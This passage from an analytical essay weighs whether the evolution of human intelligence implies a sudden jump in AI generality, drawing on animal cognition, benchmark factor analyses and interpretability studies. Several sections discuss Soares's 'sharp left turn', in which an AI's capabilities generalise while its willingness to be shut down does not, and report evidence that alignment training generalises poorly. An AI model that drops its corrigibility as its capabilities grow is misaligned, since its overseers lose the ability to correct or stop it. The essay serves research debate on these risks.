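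Larger brains evidently didn't always lead to more complicated toolmaking. During Gingerich's first phase of brain growth, between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, the number of steps hardly increased. It began to rise at about the same time as the second phase. That timing and the acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found would fit the idea that brains and culture drove each other, but the first phase doesn't show the same pattern.

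### Missing relatives

Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, attributes the wide gap between humans and chimpanzees to the extinction of all our closer relatives, which could explain the gap even if brains grew over hundreds of thousands of years. Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, died out only around 40,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, with a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, may have lived at the same time as early *Homo sapiens*.

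A gap in ability between two living species doesn't show whether ability rose gradually or jumped, because the species between them may have died out. Suppose seven species in a series once scored 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on some test. If the middle five died out, the survivors would score 10 and 70. The survivors would also score 10 and 70 if the original scores were 10, 10, 10, 70, 70, 70 and 70, a series with a real jump. This is a problem for forecasts of a sudden jump in AI that cite the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

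Fossils show intermediate brain sizes, but we can't test extinct species such as *Homo naledi* on tasks like the ABAB problem. The argument from extinction therefore removes a reason to believe in a jump, but it isn't evidence of steady progress.

### Where each explanation puts the jump

The three kinds of explanation predict jumps in different places.

| | Mechanism | Ability | Test scores | Effect on the world |
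|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new ability | Jump, in the strongest versions | Jump in every area that uses the new ability | Jump, but only on tests that simpler strategies can't solve | May come much later |
| More capacity | Steady growth | Steady for memory and speed of learning, with jumps for rules that need more items | Jumps at different times for different rules | No clear prediction |
| Culture | Small change in social learning | Small change in a person who grows up alone | Jump on social tests first | Jump once copying is accurate enough |

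The strongest versions of the first explanation come from linguists who attribute grammar to a single mutation, as Cantlon and Piantadosi note. Penn and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and say that humans and other animals differ in how closely they approximate a system that manipulates symbols. On this view, the new ability could have developed over many generations. Skull volumes can't be used to test this, because rewiring a brain doesn't necessarily make it bigger.

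Gradual growth in brain size fits the capacity theory, but it fits the others too. The theory's prediction about timing is more distinctive. If one capacity limits everything, rules that need the same amount of it should become learnable at about the same age, whether they concern people, tools or sentences. The link between false-belief tasks and other relational problems is a good start, but to test the prediction, researchers would need to follow the same children across many more kinds of task.

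The last 10,000 years or so are the best evidence for culture. Ben‐Dor and Barkai note that the human brain has become smaller since the Pleistocene ended about 11,700 years ago. Over the same time, people took up farming, built cities and invented writing. Any new ability or larger capacity that made this possible was probably in place long before, so the timing must have another cause, most likely accumulated knowledge.

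## The argument from apes and humans to a sudden jump in AI

Some researchers take the gap between chimpanzees and people as a reason to expect that AI systems will become much more general all at once. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly in design.
2. Human and chimpanzee achievements differ enormously.
3. So a modest change in design can bring a large gain in generality.
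4. AI development resembles the evolution of human intelligence in the ways that matter here.
5. So AI may gain generality in a jump.

Premise 3 doesn't follow from the first two as easily as it seems to, because achievements are effects on the world and generality is an ability, so one can jump without the other. Most critics dispute either this step or the comparison with AI in premise 4.

### Yudkowsky's two versions

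Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early version of the argument in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between two observers who have never encountered intelligence. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with early humans and so should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity", perhaps because learning in childhood compounds, or because a mind with one part missing is like a machine that can walk but not fly. When a reader objected that this was a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it proved nothing.

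In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues from the fossil record. A mutation might let the human brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should then shrink, just as someone whose rooms are bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better design made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that evolution had not reached sharply diminishing returns.

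This is a good argument for the periods when brains were growing, but the benefit is surviving offspring, which a brain can provide by outwitting rivals as well as by solving more kinds of problem. It also isn't an argument for a jump in human evolution. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence rose in proportion to the total effect of natural selection, or somewhat faster. The jump in AI comes from an added assumption that an AI could redesign itself, which no ape or early human did, so that each gain in intelligence would speed up the next.

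### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares extends the argument to behaviour in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. He imagines a company that trains AI systems in games and simulations, where they learn to follow instructions, to let operators remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then one of them starts to master subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering. Its skills carry over to the new subjects, but its willingness to be shut down does not. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

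He attributes the difference to what training reinforces. Many unrelated tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, whatever its aims are, but nothing comparable brings those aims closer to the developers'. He compares this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but did so by giving them proxies for reproduction such as hunger and sexual pleasure. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they kept pursuing the proxies, and invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

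These are two separate claims, because an AI's abilities could generalise abruptly without its behaviour getting worse. Soares bases the claim of abruptness on what he calls the one real example of intelligence being developed. He points out that humans sharply outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But people have had aeroplanes for little more than a century, and human brains had stopped growing thousands of years before that. The jump he cites is in humans' effects on the world, and its timing doesn't match any known change in the brain.

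### What evolution was selecting for

The most influential reply is *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He argues that chimpanzees were never under much selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could go unused for a long time. Traits under selection improve gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so he expects it to improve more smoothly.

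Christiano predicts smooth but still fast growth, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* adds that a real break in the trend is hard to tell from noise, even with a measure like this.

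Yudkowsky responds to the essay in a published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that evolution wasn't selecting for generality. He thinks this makes the human case more striking, because a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain still generalised to nuclear engineering. He concludes that such designs must exist, whatever evolution was selecting for.

The rejoinder shows that a jump is possible, but Christiano was arguing about how likely developers are to encounter one. He expects them to accept a slow or expensive system if that gets them generality sooner, so the first general AI should be weak. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible, but objects that it leaves open how long the weak stage would last, since developers could then give the same design a hundred times more computing power.

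He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 neutrons on average in the next round, 1,000 neutrons will almost certainly have died out after 10,000 rounds. If each produces 1.001, there will be about 22 million. The threshold here is clear, but the comparison holds only if AI design has a similar one, and we can't establish that from the history of apes and humans.

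Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gives what is probably the best answer to Christiano in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asks why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 40 per cent probability to the explanation that culture isn't much use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. This might be because a small gain in the accuracy of copying greatly increases how much knowledge survives. He gives 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation, that culture would have been useful but selection didn't favour it directly, and 15 per cent to the idea that culture was too complex for other animals to evolve.

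A thought experiment separates these explanations. Suppose breeders selected monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they built one. If Christiano is right, their progress would be much smoother than ours was. If culture is nearly useless below some level of ability, progress would still jump, even though the breeders were selecting for civilisation from the start. Ngo leans slightly towards the second outcome.

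He also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. The later such an oversight is corrected, the larger the jump may be. If an idea doubles the performance a system gets from the same computing power, it adds ten units to a system that performs at ten, and a thousand to one that performs at a thousand. Developers also often can't select for usefulness directly. They train a system on something easy to measure, such as predicting text, and hope that broader skills follow, so their position is more like evolution's than Christiano allows.

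Christiano's objection still weakens premise 4 considerably. Developers can see a system's broader skills improve and redirect their work in response, whereas evolution couldn't select chimpanzees for abilities that would benefit only their distant descendants.

### Culture and accumulated tools

The economist Robin Hanson denies that individual brains explain most of the human advantage. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes in his 2013 paper, Hanson lists perhaps four times when growth became much faster: with the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. Farming and industry spread without any known improvement in the brain. He expects another such transition, after which the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

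Hanson's alternative is still fast, since doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagree about where the growth happens. Hanson imagines many AI systems and firms trading with one another and growing together, while Yudkowsky thinks one system could grow far faster than all the others.

A comment on *Surprised by Brains* supports Hanson's view. When early humans acquired a better brain, chimpanzees couldn't copy it, because species rarely exchange genes. Human inventions spread by imitation, which limits how far the inventor gets ahead. So part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from the barrier between species rather than the size of the original improvement. Someone replied in the same discussion that people couldn't copy an AI's improvements either, since nobody can install a better cortex. This is a fair point about people falling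 behind AI, but it doesn't explain why one AI would leave other AIs behind.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that humans took two steps that can't be repeated, acquiring symbolic language and technology that improves over generations. Each step went from nothing to something, and later improvements can't match that. For example, better physics will never be as large an advance as going from no physics to some. Vinding also argues that both steps happened mainly between early and modern humans, through cultural processes that took thousands of years. If so, the achievements in premise 2 came largely from cultural changes that followed the changes to the brain in premise 1.

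Vinding uses chess to show how wide the range of human ability is. Computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. If other abilities are like this, AI should spend a long time at various human levels before it surpasses everyone. He also cites an estimate that perfect play would be only about 700 rating points above the best human, while the best human is some 2,500 points above a beginner. But chess has a ceiling, because a perfect player can't do better than win or draw. Science may have no ceiling, or a much higher one.

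Vinding overstates the case when he says chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, since people did better than trained chimpanzees at remembering six numerals. He is also wrong if he means that culture doesn't require a special brain, since a bonobo that learned the same symbol keyboard as a human child soon fell far behind the child.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains the best reply, because he first states the objection in its strongest form. People may have reached the moon because a large population could share knowledge, and no future AI can gain that advantage a second time. He answers that people may have only just begun to share knowledge. They can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, or duplicate Einstein a thousand times, as AI systems might. He acknowledges that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. But the printing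 press only improved the sharing that writing had made possible, and the gains that followed it seem to have been larger than those from writing itself.

The printing press is a good reason to think that later gains can be large, though other causes also contributed to the Industrial Revolution. But it doesn't support the original argument. If humans' advantage over apes comes from sharing knowledge, a modest change to one brain did not produce it alone, and a modest change to one AI might not produce a similar advantage either.

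### Knowledge passed between generations

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, gives a more specific explanation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Its descendants inherit its genes, which change very slowly. Culture allowed humans to pass some of what they learned on to later generations.

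Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain updates twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that makes about 1.2 billion updates, compared with one round of natural selection. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it still accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The figure is only illustrative, because it assumes one brain update counts for at least as much as one round of selection, and nobody has a common unit for the two.

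AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training billions of small ones, deleting them all, and keeping only a slight change to the design. The large model learns from text that people have accumulated over centuries, so in Pope's view AI has already had the benefit that transformed human history. He adds that if we understand what caused the human jump and that cause is absent from AI development, the human case should no longer affect our forecasts at all.

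One objection is that developers also train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each model uses far more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of the earlier training would add little. If every model uses ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest.

This answers the objection for training, but not for what models might learn afterwards. If millions of copies could pool everything they discovered while working, they might accumulate knowledge in a way that current training doesn't. Pope allows that AI could progress rapidly by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new data that teach it useful skills. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human case, and researchers can study both directly in AI.

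Chimpanzees pass on some skills, such as using sticks, but they never built up a large store of knowledge as humans did. Pope's explanation leaves open what difference in the brain accounts for this. If a small change in the human brain made copying accurate enough, then a weaker form of premise 3 survives, because a modest change gave people access to that store of knowledge. Pope gives good reasons to think that AI doesn't have the same bottleneck, so the argument now depends on the possibility that AI has a different one that a modest change could remove.

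Pope also rejects Soares's analogy with condoms. Soares treats modern people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and released into another. Pope replies that people learn their values during their own lives, so a modern person and an ancient one are more like two separately trained models. Soares could answer that ancient and modern people started with the same inherited drives, and that neither group came to care about the number of their descendants for its own sake. But developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model's behaviour and correct it during training. Soares grants that this gives them a better chance, though he doubts that their current methods are good enough.

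### AI models as relatives

AI companies use overlapping data, read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so their models are less independent as tests of the same question than crows and apes are. If all the models gained abilities in the same order, that order might come from a shared method.

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) nevertheless compares the development of AI to convergent evolution. Spiro lists 14 design features that were each invented three to five times by different research groups. One is attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of different parts of its input. He counts five inventions of attention, or four if he requires different fields of application and no authors in common. But he estimates that there are only about 20 major research groups, and even the four in the stricter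 count could have read the same papers, whereas birds and mammals could not borrow circuits from each other.

Spiro also reports that three leading language models made very similar errors on 568 forecasting questions, with a correlation of 0.77. By a standard formula, *n* cases that all have correlation *r* with each other are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent cases. Three models with this correlation are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and twenty to only 1.3. Forecasting errors are different from the way abilities develop, so these numbers don't apply directly to the question of jumps, but they show how little evidence more models can add when all of them are closely related.

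### One case and many probabilities

The human lineage is also only one case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other species that dominate less intelligent ones and finds none. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards' lives, and leopards sometimes kill them. So greater intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance. Humans may have crossed some special divide, but that doesn't tell us whether there is another above us.

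Suppose we don't know how often a lineage that reaches the chimpanzee level goes on to jump, so we treat every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Observing one jump raises the expected rate from 50 to 67 per cent, but the 90 per cent range still runs from 22 to 97 per cent. Even this update may be too large because, as Yudkowsky notes, nobody exists to observe the planets where intelligence didn't evolve. If only a species that has jumped can ask the question, it will always find a jump in its own past, so the expected rate should stay at 50 per cent.

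Commenters on Ngo's essay disagreed about what his probabilities implied. He gave 50 per cent to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and 30 per cent to the claim that developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. One commenter assumed that Christiano needed both claims and calculated an 85 per cent chance that Christiano was wrong. Another pointed out that if simple changes would transform chimpanzees, this favours a jump in AI, so the first claim would count against Christiano instead of supporting him. Ngo had become only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast transition.

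### How the animal evidence affects each premise

The animal evidence somewhat strengthens premise 1, that human and chimpanzee brains differ modestly in design, because components of abilities supposedly unique to humans appear in other species. But that difference could have built up through several smaller changes, and the species that could show us the intermediate steps are extinct.

Nobody disputes premise 2, that human and chimpanzee achievements differ enormously. The animal evidence is consistent with it but weakens the case for using achievements to measure generality. Human toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems, even though humans build spacecraft.

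Premise 3, that a modest change can bring a large gain in generality, could still be true, but the inference to it is weaker. The New Caledonian crow is perhaps the closest animal parallel, but the small change that may have made it a tool user seems to have given it a skill rather than general intelligence. Mutualism and the ABAB example show how a small change could improve many abilities at once, but both are models, and no one has observed such a jump in a living lineage.

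The animal evidence is almost irrelevant to premise 4, that AI development is relevantly similar. Developers want AI to be useful at everything and train it on human writing, and no animal lineage evolved under either condition. The evidence also doesn't bear on Soares's claim about alignment, because the test batteries measure what animals can do, not whether their aims would stay the same if they became much more capable.

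## How general abilities have grown in AI systems

Researchers can study how AI systems become more general directly, without reasoning from apes. As with animals, they can ask whether broad competence rests on separate mechanisms or a shared capacity, and whether it grows steadily or in bursts. The data on AI models are better in one respect, because hundreds of models have been given the same tests and their release dates are known.

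### A very large common factor

Several teams have looked for the equivalent of g in language models (AI systems that learn by predicting text). They tested models instead of animals, and in place of the test battery they used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used scores from July 2026 on 12 benchmarks covering academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and tasks modeled on paid professional work. Ninety-six models had scores on all 12, counting the same model at different effort settings separately. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.185 in animals and about 0.46 in a typical human test battery.

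Other samples give similar results. The largest of the four in the table is a 2024 analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) had complete scores for only 19. The table's last column shows roughly how large a first component could be by chance if the benchmarks were unrelated.

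| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by first factor | Upper edge of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 11% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 16% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 15% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 46% |

The first two rows come from factor analysis, which normally gives lower percentages than the component analysis used for the other two, so the increase down the table means little. All four results are far above the noise.

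Some teams find several factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three among 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon and colleagues, 2025) found eight among 60 models on 44 benchmarks, but it relied partly on the rule that keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1. With so many tests and so few models, unrelated scores could produce eigenvalues of up to about 3.4, so some of the eight may be noise. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) is more convincing. It found that one general factor fits the scores, but that benchmarks with similar content, such as mathematics tests, remain correlated after allowing for that factor.

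### Larger models trained on more of everything

A factor this large doesn't show that models have a single general ability. If children aged 3 to 15 were tested on reading, drawing and the long jump, their scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three. That wouldn't mean reading and jumping depend on one capacity. Size and release date have a similar effect on AI models' scores, because developers tend to make each generation larger and train it on more text, which covers law, chemistry and programming.

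Differences in model size alone could produce correlations as high as the ones Zhu found. Suppose that skill at law and skill at chemistry are unrelated among models of the same size, and that each test score is the sum of a part that depends on size and a part that doesn't. If the first part has four times the variance of the second, the two tests will correlate at 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The first principal component of twelve such tests would explain 82 per cent of the variance.

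Krakauer adds that most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers work to improve scores on benchmarks they already know. Both would strengthen the correlations.

Researchers can try to remove the effect of model size and see whether test scores still correlate. Kearns predicted each score from the model's size, then correlated the prediction errors. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about the average for a battery of human tests. Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the uncertainty range for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

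Size and date therefore probably explain only part of the factor. The rest could have a similar cause, since two models of equal size may differ in the quality of their training text or in the computing power used to train them, and better text or more computing power would help with every ability. Alternatively, separate abilities may strengthen one another, as in mutualism. A more informative test would be to train several models of the same size on different mixtures of text and check whether extra chemistry text improves their performance in law.

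Krakauer argues that the common factor has begun to break up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months, and 64 per cent after that, when developers started training models to reason at length before answering. But the last figure comes from four models, and with so few models and tests, noise alone could produce a figure as high as 100 per cent. Benchmarks also stop being informative once the best models get nearly full marks, because little variation is left to correlate. Zhu's larger and later sample still has one dominant factor, although it mixes models of different ages.

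### Uneven abilities

Models can have different strengths despite a large common factor. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the organisation also calculates scores for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads overall with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable scores 167. If the scales for the two fields are comparable, the gap between Astra's scores in them is three times its overall lead.

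The ranking of the best models depends on the field, but a recent model usually beats a much older one in every field. The common factor comes largely from comparing newer models with much older ones. It would probably look much weaker among leading models released in the same month, though there are too few of those to measure it well.

Zhu also tested how much a single score leaves out by predicting each of the four benchmarks of professional work from the other 11. A model's average score on those 11 explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The difference is small, and the average predicted better than the three factors under another family of methods, though those methods fitted the data less well.

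### The generality of a single system

A common factor reflects only differences between models, so it doesn't show how general any one of them is. If every model lacked some ability, the factor wouldn't show it.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality that applies to a single person, animal or machine. No system with limited resources can solve everything, so the paper defines a fully general system as one that solves every problem up to some level of difficulty. In its example, two agents both average 62.5 per cent on six tasks. One is consistently good at easy problems and fails mainly on hard ones, so it is closer to fully general than the other, which fails every problem in one subject, however easy. The task scores alone suggest the opposite, because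 the more general agent fails two tasks completely while the other gets at least something right on every task.

To calculate generality, researchers plot the share of problems a system solves against the problems' difficulty. The area under this curve is the system's capability, Ψ. They then multiply Ψ by the average difficulty of the problems it solved to get M. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S.

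Suppose problems range in difficulty from 0 to 10, with the same number at each level. Each of the three systems in the table solves half of the problems.

| System | What it solves | Ψ | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing above | 5 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Half of the problems at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |

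System C might solve every law problem and no chemistry problem. The problems it solves have an average difficulty of 5, so M is 5 × 5 = 25, and the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. For system A, the average difficulty is only 2.5, and the spread is zero.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that a system can be highly capable at a task without being very general. Two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well on a test of completing letter series but were less general than most of the 48 people. The programs could solve some difficult series that followed their kind of pattern but failed simple ones that didn't. Among 496 people who solved mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. A population can therefore contain general individuals without showing a strong general factor (g).

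The measure's weakness is that it depends on how researchers define difficulty. When the team compared 419 programs that classify flowers, changing the definition changed which program ranked as the most general. The problem is likely to be worse for language models. A model that proves theorems but miscounts the objects in a picture will look like a specialist if researchers rank problems by how hard people find them. But counting objects may be the harder problem if they rank problems by how much computation a solution takes.

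### The dispute over emergent abilities

The main argument about how quickly abilities appear began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one test of arithmetic with short numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored close to zero, and versions with at least that many did much better.

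Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that both give full credit or none. When they instead measured how far GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems were from the correct ones, performance improved steadily with model size. By choosing a strict enough scoring rule, they also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

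One example is a 20-step task in which, as with the hypothetical parrots' nuts, any one mistake ruins the whole task and mistakes are independent of one another.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Some tasks have 20 independent steps, and a model must get all of them right to complete the task. A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 80 per cent has become much better, but a researcher who counts only completed tasks will see almost no change. A later improvement from 90 to 99 per cent looks like a breakthrough because it raises the completion rate from 12 to 82 per cent.

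The apparent jump in ability can fairly be called a mirage, but its consequences are real. A company that needs all 20 steps done will have little use for the first model and a lot of use for the last. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects itself. If a model with 90 per cent reliability on each step corrected half of its mistakes, it would complete the task 36 per cent of the time instead of 12, so learning to check its work could have a large effect even if the work itself didn't improve.

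Scoring rules don't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text, rather than by their size. On some benchmarks, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The pattern remained when the team used scoring rules that change smoothly. Some abilities therefore seem to have a threshold, even though loss falls gradually. But a threshold on one benchmark shows a jump in only one kind of skill, and a jump in generality would require many unrelated skills to pass their thresholds at about the same time.

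### Changes of mechanism during training

Test scores can't show whether a model has started to work in a new way. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining the network itself, and the clearest results come from small networks.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues describe an abrupt change in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Attention heads are components that carry information from one place in a text to another. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Okafor" appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely continuation. This takes two heads in different layers. One marks each word with the word before it, and the other uses those marks to find what followed "Mrs" last time.

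Induction heads form only in models with more than one layer. They appear during a short period early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This is integration in the sense that applies to animals, because two heads must combine information to do a job neither could do alone. The ability is also domain-general, since it works on text about any subject. The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small models and more circumstantial for large ones.

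A sudden improvement can also hide a gradual change. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. It soon memorised the sums it was trained on but failed on new ones. Much later, its score on new sums rose quickly to almost perfect, a pattern known as grokking. The team worked out the general method the network had learned, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle. They found that this method had been developing for thousands of rounds of training before the score jumped, which happened when the network lost the memorised answers.

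Eric Michaud and colleagues suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) how many abrupt changes could add up to smooth progress. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills to learn and learns ten a day, each one abruptly. Its average score will rise by one percentage point a day, and the curve will look smooth. If large models learn this way, their general ability arrives in pieces that are too small to notice in an overall score. The theory doesn't rule out a larger jump, which could happen if many skills depended on one missing piece.

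### The record to late 2026

Google DeepMind keeps an internal index of its models' capabilities. According to the Decrypt news article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. The safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

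Weeks later, the head of the lab seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be doing much of the development work while the tasks that still need people limit the speed of progress, or the gains could have come after the earlier report. More frequent releases are poor evidence either way, because a lab can release models twice as often with half the improvement in each.

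One model above the line could be a one-off gain or the start of a steeper trend, and we can't tell which until later models are tested. Even if the index rises steadily, ability may not, for the same reason that equal steps in G may not be equal steps in what a species can do. If the error rate per step in the 20-step task halved with every new model, an index based on the logarithm of that rate would rise in a straight line, but the share of completed tasks would rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

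Forecasting ability has changed much less evenly. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
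| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots went from 20 points behind to almost level within a year. It is unclear whether they improved in a single jump or in several steps, because there is no score for the second half of 2025, when much of the change may have happened. The apparent decline before the improvement may be due to chance or a change in the questions.

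The tie also depends on which results one compares. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. But professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring, although the best bot team's score had hardly changed. A separate comparison, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, supports the view that the gap has nearly closed.

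Forecasting draws on knowledge of many subjects, so it's a better sign of generality than most single skills. But a forecasting bot is a language model plus whatever its maker adds, such as instructions and ways of searching for news. Better additions could raise bots' forecasting scores sharply even if the underlying models had improved at a constant rate.

### Whether trained behaviour carries over

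Soares predicted that an AI's skills would carry over to new subjects but its good behaviour would not. Developers now have some evidence on how far behaviour carries over, though only from one company's models.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older versions of Anthropic's Claude on fictional dilemmas in which the model could misbehave. Training a model on cases resembling the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, although giving advice is a very different task from behaving well in a dilemma. Training models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

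Varied training also seemed to help cuttlefish apply a rule to unfamiliar items. In both cases, how far the learner generalised depended on the content of the training, so a failure to generalise may result from narrow training rather than a fixed property of the learner.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in a narrow range of situations.

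This gives Soares's prediction some support. But he was describing a system whose abilities suddenly expand, and neither source tests what happens to behaviour when they do. The sources also don't measure ability and behaviour on the same scale. A fair comparison would teach one model a skill and a rule of conduct from equally narrow sets of examples, then test both in the same unfamiliar situations.

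## Warning signs of a jump in generality

Evidence from animals and small networks suggests five warning signs of a jump in generality that are more specific than a rise in overall test scores. Overall scores are a poor warning because they can rise smoothly while the way a system works changes, or leap because the scoring is strict. Each of the five signs can also appear for reasons unrelated to generality, so researchers need to know how often it gives false alarms.

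*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measures the false alarms directly. It uses an earlier change inside a language model to predict when the model will form induction heads, the components that continue repeated sequences, and it includes training runs in which the ability could not develop. The earlier change gave no false alarms in ten such runs with simple artificial languages, but it gave one in each of ten runs with a language where attending to the previous word was useful in itself. A combination of signals gave no false alarms in either kind of language and still tracked when induction heads formed in the other runs. But even if the true rate of false alarms were 26 per cent, ten runs would produce none about one time in 20.

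### Unrelated scores that rise together

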